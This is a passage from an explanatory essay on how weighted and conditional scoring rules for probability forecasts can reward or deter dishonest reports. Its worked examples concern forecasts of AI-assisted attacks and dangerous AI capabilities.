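Lerch and colleagues found similar reversals in real data. They compared four statistical models that forecast US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. For growth one quarter ahead, the best model over the whole period let its parameters and volatility change over time. Its average log score was 0.833 (lower is better), against 1.044 for a simpler model with constant volatility. They then kept only the quarters in which the economy grew by less than 0.1%, about a tenth of the total. In those quarters the simpler model came first with 1.626, and the model with changing volatility scored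 2.016. The simpler model generally gave wider ranges, which probably helped when only surprising outcomes counted.

In the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than one quarter ahead, even though the four-quarter forecasts used older information. Each restricted sample had only about ten quarters, so chance may have played a part. The simulation is more convincing on this point because it has about 500 extreme cases.

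There is also some evidence about human forecasters. Lerch and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Denrell and Fang, which found that economists in a Wall Street Journal survey who did better on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall. This may be because they predicted extreme outcomes more often.

According to Lerch and colleagues, the only real remedy is to count every case. They see no problem in grouping cases by the forecast probability, for example to check whether events given a 10% chance happened a tenth of the time. Grouping by outcome makes that check useless. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of a thousand possible attacks and ten happen, she will look badly wrong if only those ten are counted.

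### What common schemes reward

Organisers rarely write down w₁ and w₀, but several natural-looking schemes use them implicitly. In *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather*, Allen, Bhend and colleagues (2022) warn that giving more weight to more damaging outcomes generally makes a proper score improper, even though the approach seems intuitive.

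The most obvious case is a severity weight set after the outcome is known. If a committee will weight the attack question by how bad the attack was, forecasters can adjust their reports to the weight they expect. Suppose the weight is 1 if there is no attack and the number of deaths divided by 100 if there is one. Two forecasters both put the probability of an attack at 1%, but one expects an average of 1,500 deaths if an attack passes the threshold, and the other expects 3,000. They therefore expect weights of 15 and 30 if an attack happens, and the reports that maximize their expected scores are about 13% and 23%. Anyone comparing those reports would think the forecasters disagreed about the likelihood of an attack rather than its death toll.

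A weight chosen late can be harmless. If the organisers halve a question's weight because they notice that it duplicates another, and would have done so whatever the answer, nobody gains by misreporting. But a weight that depends on some other event distorts forecasts whenever that event is related to the question.

Dropping every question where nothing happened sets w₀ to zero, and dropping only some of them lowers it part of the way. Suppose an organiser has thousands of questions about possible AI incidents, too many to investigate. She keeps every question where an incident occurred and a random tenth of the rest. On average, each No now counts a tenth as much as a Yes, so a forecaster who believes 1% again gets the best expected score by saying 9.2%. The organiser can fix this by giving each remaining No question a weight of 10, so that it also stands in for the nine she dropped.

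MacKay points out that a payoff can depend on the event without encouraging dishonest forecasts, as long as it doesn't depend on the forecast. Giving every forecaster the same bonus when an attack happens therefore doesn't change anyone's best forecast. But it also doesn't reward the people who saw the attack coming, which is usually the purpose of the bonus.

Suppose the organisers take 1 point off the Brier penalty of anyone who gave at least 10% to an attack that happens. A forecaster who believes the probability is 1% can say 10% instead. This raises her expected penalty by (0.10 − 0.01)² = 0.0081, but the bonus lowers it by 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, so she gains. Anyone who believes the probability is between about 0.84% and 10% does best by saying exactly 10%. An official who would act at 5% could no longer tell which of these forecasters believe the probability is that high.

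Rare events produce low Brier scores, since someone who always says 1% about events that happen 1% of the time averages about 0.01. To make scores comparable across sets of questions, an organiser might divide the average score by f(1 − f), where f is the observed base rate, the share of questions that resolve Yes. MacKay warns that such comparisons can become improper if f comes from the same events that the forecasters are predicting.

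The distortion can make forecasters understate the danger. Suppose there are 100 questions, and a forecaster is sure that exactly one of the first 99 will resolve Yes. If the last question also resolves Yes, f rises from 1% to 2%, and the divisor roughly doubles, from 0.0099 to 0.0196. Her penalty on the last question counts about half as much after a Yes as after a No. If she believes the probability is 10%, her best report is about 5.3%. Using a value of f from earlier years would remove the incentive, because the divisor would be constant.

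Some organisers may instead want Yes and No answers to contribute equally to the total, so they weight each Yes by 1/f and each No by 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of questions that resolve Yes. If f is 1%, a Yes counts 99 times as much as a No, and a forecaster who believes the probability is 1% gets the best expected score by reporting 50%. Taking f from earlier years doesn't remove this incentive here, because the weight still depends on the answer.

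Meteorologists have long used a related idea, the equitable score, under which every constant forecast has the same expected score when outcomes follow the local base rate. A forecaster therefore gains nothing by always saying "dry" in a desert. One equitable score, SEEPS, is widely used to judge rainfall forecasts, including those from AI weather models. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, show that the best forecast under such scores can depend on the climate even when the forecaster's beliefs are the same. For example, a forecaster with identical beliefs about tomorrow's rain in a dry place and a wet one can get the best expected SEEPS score by giving a much wetter forecast for the dry place.

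For a yes-or-no warning, an equitable score has to penalize a miss in proportion to 1 − f and a false alarm in proportion to f, where f is the base rate. The forecaster then does best by saying Yes whenever her probability is above the base rate. A 5% chance of an attack would be a Yes in a country where the base rate is 1% and a No in one where it is 10%, although an official in either country might need to act at the same probability. Taggart and Loveday also construct equitable scores for stated probabilities, and these scores are proper, though not strictly proper.

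If each question is weighted by the forecaster's own stated probability, she can remove a question from her score by saying 0%, even if she is almost certain that an attack is coming. A minimum probability creates a similar problem. Suppose the organisers score only the questions to which a forecaster gives at least 5%. If she believes the probability is 8%, she expects a penalty of about 0.074 for saying so and none for saying 4.9%.

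Choosing which cases to score based on the competing forecasts is also risky. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency comparing two systems' forecasts of heavy rain, defined as at least 20 mm in an hour. System B's developers can see system A's forecast before issuing their own.

- If the agency scores the hours when either system forecasts heavy rain, B's developers can raise a lower forecast to exactly 20 mm whenever they expect that to beat A. This brings the hour into the comparison.
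- If the agency also scores the hours when heavy rain falls, B's developers have a further trick. When they don't want to bring an hour in, they forecast 19.9 mm, because the hour will count only if the rain turns out to be heavy.
- If only A's forecast decides, B's developers have no reason to misreport. A's developers, however, can keep every forecast below 20 mm and prevent any comparison.

An organiser who wants to weight questions by how dangerous they look can ask a panel of people who aren't competing, and fix the weights before forecasting starts.

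### Questions that can end early

Weights can also depend on the outcome because of when a question resolves. Forecasting sites often let people update their forecasts while a question is open, then average each person's score over time. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve Yes at any time before then, but it can't resolve No until 2030. If the site averages only over the days before the question resolves, each early day counts for much more after an early Yes than after a No.

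Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, work through an example. An event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks. Otherwise it will not happen, and the question closes with a No after a year. A forecaster says x for the first two weeks and, if nothing happens, 0% from then on. After a Yes, the question has lasted only two weeks, so her average Brier score is (1 − x)². After a No, those two weeks are 2 out of 52, so it is (2/52)x². The weights are therefore w₁ = 1 and w₀ = 2/52, and the distortion formula gives

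x = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) ≈ 74%.

So a forecaster who believes 10% does best by saying 74%. The effect grows as the early period gets shorter relative to the whole question. If the event has a 1% chance of happening after one day, and the question otherwise runs for two years, the best report on the first day is about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86% for this case, but that seems to be an arithmetic slip.)

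The distortion is smaller when the danger is spread over time. In another of their examples, an event has a 25% chance of happening each day for several days. Honest forecasts get an expected score of 0.193, while forecasts mostly pushed towards 0% or 100% get 0.182, which is better because lower scores are better. Under a corrected version of the score, the honest forecasts do better, with 0.154 against 0.160.

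According to Sempere and Lawsen, Good Judgment Open and other sites on the same software used this kind of average. They point to a question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, where the crowd's probability started out too high, as we would expect from the incentive. They don't think people exaggerated deliberately, and one question is weak evidence. They also give a more worrying hypothetical example. If someone had asked at the start of the Cuban missile crisis whether there would be a nuclear exchange within two years, the score would have rewarded exaggeration just when leaders most needed an honest forecast. A question about an AI-assisted attack by 2030 would create the same incentive if it opened during a crisis.

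Metaculus avoids the problem with what it calls score truncation, which always averages scores over the question's full scheduled life. If the question resolves early, every forecaster gets a score of zero for the remaining time. In the two-week example, the first two weeks then count for 2/52 of the total whichever way the question resolves, so the best report is 10% again. Metaculus describes each day, or even each second, as a separate question whose weight must be the same as the others' or at least decided in advance.

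Truncation has the side effect of giving small scores to people who correctly forecast an early event. If someone gives an attack a 90% chance from the first day of a year-long question and it happens two weeks later, they get credit for only two weeks of the year. The site's help page has an entry for users who wonder why they got a small score when they were right. An organiser who wants to reward early warnings more can give the early days more weight, provided she sets those weights before the question opens.

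Truncation also can't help with a ranking published before 2030. By the end of 2027, the attack question may have resolved Yes but can't have resolved No, so an interim ranking that counts only resolved questions gives every No a weight of zero. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster in the top 1% on CSET-Foretell who noticed this about a question on antitrust lawsuits against large technology companies. A Yes would soon earn him a lot of points, but a No would probably take five years to arrive, and he didn't expect to care by then. An organiser can remove the incentive to overstate the chance of a Yes by leaving the question out of everyone's score until 2030, or by asking a separate question for each year, so that Noes arrive as regularly as any Yeses.

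## What if a question matters only when something else happens?

A weight can also depend on the answer to a different question. The official who has to act only if a developer announces a dangerous capability cares much more about the attack question in that case. To serve her, an organiser might give the attack question a weight of 10 if the capability arrives and 1 if it doesn't. This distorts forecasts too, as weighting by whether an attack happens does.

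Suppose a forecaster thinks the capability has a 20% chance of arriving. She puts the chance of a major attack at 30% if the capability arrives and 2% if it doesn't. Her overall probability of an attack is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 7.6%.

| Future | Her probability | Weight | Probability × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and attack | 6.0% | 10 | 0.600 |
| Capability, no attack | 14.0% | 10 | 1.400 |
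| No capability, attack | 1.6% | 1 | 0.016 |
| No capability, no attack | 78.4% | 1 | 0.784 |
| Total | 100% | | 2.800 |

The two futures with an attack contribute 0.616 to the weighted total of 2.8, so her best report is 22%. This is the single-question distortion formula applied to four futures instead of two. Under the Brier score, she expects a weighted penalty of 0.539 if she says 7.6% and 0.480 if she says 22%. With heavier weights, her best report would approach 30%, which is her answer to a different question, how likely an attack is if the capability arrives.

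### Levinstein's theorem

The same problem came up in philosophy. Some philosophers try to explain what makes beliefs rational by assuming that only accuracy makes a belief valuable. They measure accuracy with proper scoring rules and use the results to argue, for example, that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. In *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory*, Levinstein (2018) objects that how much a belief matters can depend on what else is true.

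One of his examples is Dave, who wants to know all about the most important problem facing humanity. If runaway superintelligent AI threatens to wipe people out, Dave most wants accurate beliefs about machine learning. If the main threat is global warming, he most wants accurate beliefs about the carbon cycle, and if it is famine, about crop yields. Another example is Lyndon Johnson, who almost lost the Senate race that saved his political career. If he had lost, five volumes of detail about his life would not be worth knowing.

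Levinstein asks whether a measure of accuracy can allow for this and still have four properties that these philosophers usually want:

- Additive: the total score is the sum of a separate score for each stated probability.
- Truth-directed: if one person's probabilities are at least as close to the truth as another's on every question, and closer on at least one, that person gets the better score.
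- Differentiable: the score changes smoothly as a stated probability changes.
- Proper: anyone whose probabilities are consistent with each other expects them to score better than any others would. (This is strict propriety in the terms used so far.)

He proves that no such measure exists if a question's weight can differ between two possible worlds in which the question has the same answer. This problem doesn't arise when each question has a fixed weight. He sets aside weights that depend only on the question's own answer, because proper scoring rules can handle some of the cases that motivate such weights.

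The proof relies on the fact that forecasters can agree on the probability of an attack but disagree about how it relates to the capability. Take a second forecaster who also gives the capability a 20% chance but thinks an attack has a 7.6% chance with or without it. Her best report under the tenfold weight is 7.6%. A third also gives the capability a 20% chance, but thinks it would provoke such a severe crackdown that an attack would have a 2% chance with it and 9% without it. His overall probability is also 7.6%, but his best report is 4%. A proper rule would have to make 7.6% the best report for all three.

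In his general argument, Levinstein first notes that a forecaster can adjust each stated probability separately under an additive rule, so the whole score is proper only if the score for each question is. He then moves a little probability between two worlds where the question has the same answer but a different weight. The probability of the answer stays the same, but the weighted total changes, and so does the best report. If the first forecaster shifts one percentage point from attacks without the capability to attacks with it, her overall probability stays at 7.6%, but her best report rises from 22% to 24.4%.

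### Translating the forecast before scoring it

Janda (2023), in *A scoring rule and global inaccuracy measure for contingent varying importance*, accepts the theorem but claims that a different kind of rule can have all four properties and still let importance vary. His rule translates the stated probability into another number before scoring. For the first forecaster, the translation turns 7.6% into 22%, leaves 0% and 100% unchanged, and is linear between those points. The organiser takes the Brier score of the translated number and multiplies it by 10 or 1. The forecaster still wants the organiser to score 22%, but she can now achieve this by honestly stating 7.6%.

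Janda proves that the rule is strictly proper. However, the translation depends on a probability function P, here the first forecaster's probabilities for all four futures. Without P, the organiser can't know that 7.6% should become 22%. Janda's worked example uses a fair coin, for which everyone knows P.

Suppose the organiser builds the rule around the first forecaster's P and applies it to everyone. The second forecaster, who thinks the capability makes no difference, wants the organiser to score 7.6%. The translation multiplies every number below 7.6% by 0.22/0.076, or about 2.9, so she has to state 2.6%. Under the plain tenfold weight, she had no reason to misreport. Using an average of many forecasters' probabilities wouldn't help much either, because the rule would then suit only those whose beliefs matched the average.

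Janda concedes that needing P is "a demanding assumption" and that he doesn't know a way around it. For a smooth rule that scores the attack probability on its own, there isn't one. Let f(x) be the penalty for stating x if the capability arrives and an attack happens, g(x) the penalty if an attack happens without the capability, and h(x) the penalty in some future with no attack. One possible forecaster gives probability x to the first of these futures and 1 − x to the last. For honesty to be her best policy, the derivatives must satisfy

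x f′(x) + (1 − x) h′(x) = 0.

Another possible forecaster gives probability x to an attack without the capability and 1 − x to the same attack-free future. For her, x g′(x) + (1 − x) h′(x) = 0. So f′(x) = g′(x), and the two penalties can differ only by a constant. Adding a constant when the capability arrives doesn't make accuracy matter more. Janda's rule avoids this result only because it changes whenever P changes.

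An organiser who doesn't know P can ask for it. Properization, Brehmer and Gneiting's general method for repairing improper rules, would work as follows in this case.

1. The forecaster states her probabilities for all four futures.
2. The organiser works out which report would minimize her expected penalty under the flawed rule if those were her real beliefs.
3. The organiser scores that report under the flawed rule.

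In effect, the organiser does the exaggerating for her. If she states her real beliefs, the organiser submits the report that gives her the lowest expected penalty, so she can't do better by stating anything else. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) gives the same argument for almost any decision. A scoring rule is proper if the forecaster's penalty is the loss that results from taking the action that would be best if her forecast were right.

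Properization doesn't always produce a useful rule. Applied to absolute error, it produces a rule that depends only on whether the forecast was on the right side of 50%, so 3% and 40% get the same score. It can also fail if the flawed rule has no best report. For example, if a rule divides the squared error by the forecaster's stated variance, she can always improve her score by stating a larger variance.

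If the organiser applies the tenfold weight but scores only the reweighted probability of an attack, the first forecaster could claim that an attack has a 22% chance whether or not the capability arrives. In every future, her score would be the same as for an honest report, so the rule would be proper but not strictly proper. Scoring the reweighted probabilities of all four futures removes this loophole.

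The log score shows what the repaired rule rewards. After reweighting, the capability has a probability of 2/2.8, or 71.4%, and the combination of capability and attack has a probability of 0.714 × 0.3, or 21.4%. If both happen, the penalty is

10 × (−ln 0.214) = 10 × (−ln 0.714) + 10 × (−ln 0.3).

The last term is ten times the ordinary log score for a forecast that an attack has a 30% chance if the capability arrives. The organiser could therefore ask for that probability directly and give its score a weight of 10.

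### Asking the conditional questions

The organiser asks three questions: whether the capability will arrive, how likely an attack is if it does, and how likely an attack is if it doesn't. The last two are conditional, and the organiser scores only the one whose condition comes true.

Forecasting sites can already ask questions that depend on another event. *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes Metaculus' format, which links a "parent" question to a "child" question. In one example, the site's forecasters gave Alphabet's market value a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion if Bing reached 5% of the search market and a 44% chance if it didn't. McCaslin and colleagues collected similar probabilities for *Conditional Trees*, but used them to measure how informative a question was.

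Each conditional question can have its own fixed weight. Let c be the forecaster's probability that the capability arrives, and let a and b be her probabilities of an attack with and without it. She states x, y and z for these three numbers, and the weights are u, v and w. Under the Brier score, her expected penalty is

u(x − c)² + cv(y − a)² + (1 − c)w(z − b)²

plus a part that doesn't depend on what she states. The weight v is multiplied by c because the organiser scores y only if the capability arrives. But c is her real belief, so nothing she states can change it. Each stated number appears in one squared term, and as long as the weights are positive and c is strictly between 0 and 1, only honest answers make all three terms zero. The same argument works for any strictly proper rule, because each conditional question contributes its expected score multiplied by a positive constant.

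*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves the result for any number of conditions. If a condition has no chance of occurring, the forecaster can say anything about what would follow.

The organiser can now set v to 10 and w to 1, so that accuracy about the attack counts ten times as much if the capability arrives. The first forecaster says 20%, 30% and 2%, and the organiser can work out the overall 7.6% from those. The official gets the 30% she needs, which a report of 22% would have hidden. She can also see how far the three forecasters disagree. They all put the overall chance of an attack at 7.6%, but they put the chance of an attack if the capability arrives at 30%, 7.6% and 2%.

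The capability question needs a score too. Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, show that multiplying the score of a reweighted forecast by the weight gives a proper rule. But if the weight is zero whenever the condition fails, the score doesn't depend on how likely the forecaster thought the condition was. Two people who say 30% for an attack given the capability would get the same score even if one gave the capability a 20% chance and the other 2%. Holzmann and Klar fix this by adding a proper score for the probability of the condition, which here means scoring the capability question.

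Scoring conditional questions doesn't contradict Levinstein's theorem, because the resulting score isn't additive in his sense. The probability of an attack given the capability is the probability of both happening divided by the probability of the capability arriving. Levinstein considers giving up additivity but doubts that it is well motivated, and says it is unknown whether a suitable non-additive measure exists. The philosophers he is arguing with also have to score beliefs that contradict each other, since they want to show that such beliefs are irrational. An organiser doesn't have that problem here, because any three answers between 0% and 100% are consistent with each other.

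Metaculus points out that two events may be related because one causes the other or because a third factor causes both. The gap between 30% and 2% might partly reflect a belief that the capability will arrive only if security at AI companies is poor. If so, the official could not bring the risk all the way down to 2% by blocking the capability.

### Unlikely conditions get little attention

Because v is multiplied by c, forecasters have less incentive to work on a conditional question when its condition is unlikely. If the capability has a 20% chance of arriving, a weight of 10 on the conditional question gives the same incentive as a weight of 2 on an ordinary question. If the chance is 1%, the same weight is equivalent to a weight of only 0.1. In the earlier model, where hours of work rise with the square root of the weight, a forecaster would then spend about a third as long on this question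 as on an equally tractable ordinary question with a weight of 1. Forecasters would therefore have little reason to work beforehand on an answer that the official may rely on in an emergency.

An organiser can compensate by dividing the question's weight by an estimate of the condition's probability. For a 1% condition, a weight of 100 makes the incentive as strong as an ordinary question's, and a weight of 1,000 makes it ten times as strong. The estimate doesn't have to be accurate to keep forecasters honest, but the organiser must fix it in advance and must not take it from the forecaster being scored. If the organiser divides the first forecaster's Brier score on the attack question by her own stated probability of the capability, gives the capability question a weight of 1, and does not score the question about attacks without the capability, she does best by raising her stated probability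 from 20% to about 36%.

A question that counts only if an event with a 1% chance happens, and then has a weight of 100, will contribute nothing to the score 99 times out of 100. The other time, it may decide the whole ranking. To score a forecaster on ten such questions, an organiser would need to ask roughly a thousand.

Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, a guide to software for weighted scores, describes a related problem that arises when forecasters give a full probability distribution and the organiser derives the conditional forecast from it. If a forecaster gives the condition zero probability, the conditional forecast is undefined and can't be scored. Allen therefore recommends this kind of score only if every outcome has a positive weight or the events of interest aren't rare. Asking for the conditional probability directly avoids this problem, but someone who is sure the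 condition won't occur has no incentive to answer carefully.

### When the forecast affects the condition

The proof for conditional questions assumes that forecasters can't influence whether the condition occurs. This is reasonable if the condition is a laboratory test result, but less so if it is a decision by someone who reads the forecasts.

Suppose a developer will release a model unless the forecast probability of an attack after release is above 40%. A forecaster believes this probability is 30%, and that an attack has a 2% chance if the developer holds the model back. If she reports 30%, the developer releases the model and her expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If she reports 50% instead, the developer holds it back, so the 50% is never scored, and her expected score on the other question is 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02. If the release question had ten times the weight, her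 expected penalty for reporting 30% would be 2.1, and misreporting would reduce her penalty by about 2.08 instead of about 0.19.

Boeken and colleagues give a milder version in which a forecaster falsely predicts a terrible jam on a road where traffic is hard to predict, so drivers take another road where traffic is easier to predict. The researchers prove that ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee honesty if a forecast may influence the condition at all, even when it affects the outcome only through that condition.

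One remedy is to make the decision partly at random. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a market in which every possible action keeps some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts. Forecasters expect the same payoff as they would from separate, strictly proper markets. But this would sometimes mean releasing a model that might help someone kill thousands of people, even after forecasters had warned against it. It is safer to condition the question on something testers can establish, such as whether the model crosses the capability threshold, and leave the release decision out of the scoring.

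## Can a missed disaster cost more than a false alarm without rewarding dishonesty?

A score can penalize a miss more than a false alarm without rewarding dishonesty if the penalties come from a decision that someone actually faces. The official's precaution costs 2 and prevents a harm of 100. If she takes it and no attack was coming, she wastes 2. If she doesn't take it and an attack comes, she loses 100 instead of 2, so the mistake adds 98 to her loss. A miss is 49 times as bad for her as a false alarm, but she doesn't want forecasters to exaggerate, because she already allows for the difference by acting at a probability of 2% instead of 50%. If a forecaster turned 1% into 9.2% on her behalf, the difference would count twice, and she would take a precaution that costs more than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

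### A score for one decision

Dividing the official's costs by 100 gives 0.02 for a false alarm and 0.98 for a miss. Anyone who acts when the probability exceeds a threshold c can rescale her costs the same way, so that a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c.

Now suppose the forecaster is penalized by these amounts. If she believes the probability is p, her expected penalty is (1 − p)c if the official acts and p(1 − c) if the official doesn't. Subtracting the first from the second leaves p − c, so acting gives the smaller expected penalty exactly when p is above c. An honest report always leads the official to the choice with the smaller expected penalty, which makes the rule proper. Like any rule that depends only on which side of a threshold the forecast falls, it isn't strictly proper.

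The penalties for a miss and a false alarm have to match the threshold. Multiplying a penalty by 49 when an attack happens rewards dishonesty because nothing else in the rule changes to balance it. The bonus of 1 point for anyone who gave at least 10% to an attack that happens had the same flaw. At a threshold of 10%, the penalty for a miss should be nine times the penalty for a false alarm. The organiser should therefore balance the bonus by taking 1/9 of a point from everyone who said at least 10% when no attack happens. A forecaster who believes 1% but says 10% then expects to gain 0.01 points from the bonus and lose 0.11 points to the deduction.

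*Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) studies a similar addition for questions with several possible answers, a fixed penalty whenever the answer the forecaster rated most likely is wrong. The Brier and log scores remain strictly proper with this penalty, given a consistent rule for ties.

### Adding up many decisions

Most forecasts have multiple readers with different thresholds. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) considers someone who doesn't yet know which decisions she will face. The weight on each threshold is the chance of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the expected stakes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the official uses the forecast, with a threshold of 2% and stakes of 100, and a 90% chance that someone else uses it instead, with a threshold of 50% and stakes of 4. The weights are then 10 on the 2% threshold and 3.6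 on the 50% threshold.

The forecaster's total penalty is the weighted sum of the readers' losses from their mistakes. An honest report is best at every threshold, so it is also best for the sum. If every part of the scale from 0 to 1 has some weight, the rule is strictly proper, because any misstatement would mislead some possible reader.

With a threshold weight of w(c), a forecaster who states x pays

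- after a Yes: the integral of (1 − c)w(c) from x to 1
- after a No: the integral of c·w(c) from 0 to x.

Readers with thresholds above x don't act, so they lose if the event happens, while readers with thresholds below x act and lose if it doesn't.

The converse also holds: apart from constants and a few odd cases, every proper score for a yes-or-no question is a sum of this kind. The proof is short when the penalties are smooth. Let f(x) be the penalty after a Yes and g(x) the penalty after a No. Honesty can be the best policy for every p only if p f′(p) + (1 − p)g′(p) = 0, which means that

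g′(p)/p = −f′(p)/(1 − p).

If we call this shared value w(p) and integrate, we get the two penalties above. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) traces the smooth case to a 1966 paper. It credits the general theorem, which also covers scores that jump at a threshold, to Mark Schervish's *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989).

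A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, since the integral of 2(1 − c) from x to 1 is (1 − x)². A weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) gives the log score, since the integral of 1/c from x to 1 is −ln x. The V-shaped rule that Li and colleagues found best for motivating research puts all its weight on one threshold, the prior.

### Which of two errors is worse?

If a forecaster states x when the real probability is p, only readers with thresholds between x and p make the wrong choice. Each one's expected loss is the distance between p and her threshold. The expected penalty therefore rises by the integral of |p − c|w(c) over thresholds c between x and p.

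Suppose one forecaster says 0.4% when the real probability is 3%, and another says 55% when it is 50%. The Brier score adds an expected penalty of 0.0007 for the first and 0.0025 for the second, so it penalizes the error near 50% almost four times as heavily. The log score adds 0.035 and 0.005, so it penalizes the error near zero about seven times as heavily.

The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so it gives those between 50% and 55% almost twice as much total weight as those between 0.4% and 3%. The log score gives the thresholds between 0.4% and 3% about ten times as much weight as those between 50% and 55%. For the attack question, the log score's weighting seems better. The official would want to act at 3% and would do nothing at 0.4%, while few people planning for an attack would act at 55% but not at 50%.

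The log score can give too much weight to differences between tiny probabilities, though. Levinstein cares whether the chance of his house burning down within a year is 1% or 0.01%, because that affects how much he would pay for insurance. He would ignore the risk whether it was one in a million or one in ten million. Yet if the house does burn down, the log score separates those last two forecasts by 2.3, the same gap as between 1% and 10%.

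### Putting more weight on low thresholds

The Brier and log scores both give equal weight to the thresholds c and 1 − c. A reader who would act at 2% counts as much as one who would act only at 98% and considers a false alarm 49 times as bad as a miss. So a forecast of 10% for an attack that happens gets the same penalty as a forecast of 90% for one that doesn't. An organiser can penalise misses more heavily by putting more weight on low thresholds than on high ones.

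Buja and colleagues offer a convenient set of weights, called the beta family:

w(c) = c^(α − 1) × (1 − c)^(β − 1).

Setting α and β to 0 gives the log score, and setting both to 1 gives half the Brier score, which ranks forecasters the same way as the full Brier score. As both increase together, the weight concentrates around 50%, until the score depends only on which side of 50% the forecast was on. If α is smaller than β, low thresholds get more weight.

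When α and β are positive, β/α is how many times larger the penalty is for giving 0% to something that happens than for giving 100% to something that doesn't. With α = 1 and β = 3, the penalty for a forecast of x is (1 − x)⁴/4 after a Yes and x²/2 − 2x³/3 + x⁴/4 after a No. The penalty is then 0.164 for giving 10% to an attack that happens and 0.083 for giving 90% to one that doesn't.

An organiser could match the official's ratio of 49 with α = 1 and β = 49, but that would put nearly all the weight on very low thresholds, so forecasts of 15% and 40% would get almost the same score whatever happened. Merkle and Steyvers call such rules "practically non-strict" in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, because honest forecasting still gives the best expected score, but some large misstatements barely worsen it.

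They also tested how much the choice of rule matters by scoring ten volunteers' forecasts of the same 21 world events. Earlier researchers had usually found that the common rules rank people in much the same order, but the Brier and log rankings had a correlation of only 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The person who came third under the Brier score came last under the log score, because some of that person's extreme forecasts were wrong. With so few people and questions, much of the difference between the rankings could be due to chance. But lists of AI risk questions are often about as short, so the choice of rule will probably affect who wins there too.

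MacKay suggests a lopsided score for earthquake forecasts. He writes it as a reward, X ln x + 1 − x, where X is 1 if there is an earthquake and 0 if there isn't. As a penalty, shifted so that a perfect forecast costs nothing, it is

- after an earthquake: x − 1 − ln x
- after no earthquake: x.

The expected penalty is x − p ln x − p, and its derivative is 1 − p/x. The derivative is negative when x is below p and positive when x is above p, so the score is strictly proper. A forecast of exactly zero has to be ruled out unless the forecaster will accept an infinite penalty if the event happens. The threshold weight is 1/c, so the score belongs to the beta family, with α = 0 and β = 1.

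Under this score, the penalty for a false alarm never exceeds 1, while the penalty for a miss has no upper limit. Someone who says 10% instead of one in a million adds a tenth of a point to her penalty when nothing happens. If an earthquake strikes, her penalty is 1.4 instead of 12.8. The score also penalizes overconfidence much more near 0% than near 100%. Saying 0.4% when the real probability is 3% adds 0.034 to the expected penalty, almost as much as under the log score. Saying 99.6% when the real probability is 97% adds 0.0003, about a hundredth of what the log score adds.

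Winkler (1994), in *Evaluating Probabilities*, wanted asymmetry for a different reason. Under the usual rules, a forecaster with accurate probabilities expects her worst score on questions where the correct probability is 50%, even if that probability is hard to work out. He developed a family of asymmetric scores meant to measure skill better and to make scores from different situations more comparable, and applied one to forecasts of rain and snow.

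A score of this type can compare each forecast with a baseline, such as a 1% chance of an attack. The organiser subtracts the baseline's Brier score from the forecaster's, then divides the result by 0.01² if the forecast was below 1% and by 0.99² if it was above. Repeating the baseline always scores zero, and a perfect forecast always scores −1. The score is strictly proper, but its threshold weight is 20,000 below 1% and only about 2 above it. The gap between 0.1% and 0.9% therefore counts about a hundred times as much as the gap between 2% and 10%. This may be reasonable for measuring skill against the baseline, but it would suit the official badly because her 2% threshold is in the range where the weight is low.

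### A developer who would act somewhere between 1% and 10%

Suppose an AI developer will add safeguards to a model if the risk of an attack is high enough. Its managers agree that a risk below 1% wouldn't justify the expense and a risk above 10% would, but they haven't agreed on a threshold in between. The simplest choice is to give equal weight to every threshold from 1% to 10% and none to the rest.

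*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that this needs no integration. The organiser moves any forecast outside the range to the nearer end, so 0.2% becomes 1% and 60% becomes 10%. She then takes the Brier score of the result and subtracts the lowest score possible for that outcome, which is 0.81 after an attack and 0.0001 after no attack. The largest penalty is now 0.1701 for a miss and 0.0099 for a false alarm, a ratio of about 17. The paper's formula for the readers' average loss gives twice the correct value, but this doesn't affect any ranking.

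Restricting the score can change which forecaster ranks higher. Suppose there are many questions like the attack question, each with a real probability of 7%, and Ana always says 1% while Ben always says 15%. Ana has the better expected Brier score, because she is off by six percentage points and Ben by eight. But her forecasts would mislead the developer if its threshold is between 1% and 7%. Ben's would mislead it only if the threshold is between 7% and 10%, since the developer has ruled out anything higher. Ben therefore does better under the restricted score, with an added expected penalty of 0.0009 compared with Ana's 0.0036.

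With a weight of zero outside the range, a forecaster who believes the risk is 12% can say 90% without changing their score, and one who believes it is 0.9% can say zero. This gives them no reason to lie, but it also doesn't deter them if they have another reason. Someone campaigning for tighter regulation might prefer the 90%, and someone who works for the developer might prefer the zero. Research that would move a forecaster from 15% to 60% also wouldn't improve their score. If an insurer with a threshold of 30% later wants to use the forecasts, it won't be able to tell from their past scores whose high forecasts to trust.

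The organiser can fix this by keeping a little weight everywhere, for example by multiplying the restricted score by 100 and adding the ordinary Brier score.

| Forecast | Restricted score, attack | Restricted score, no attack | Combined score, attack | Combined score, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1701 | 0.0000 | 18.01 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 0.1701 | 0.0000 | 17.99 | 0.00 |
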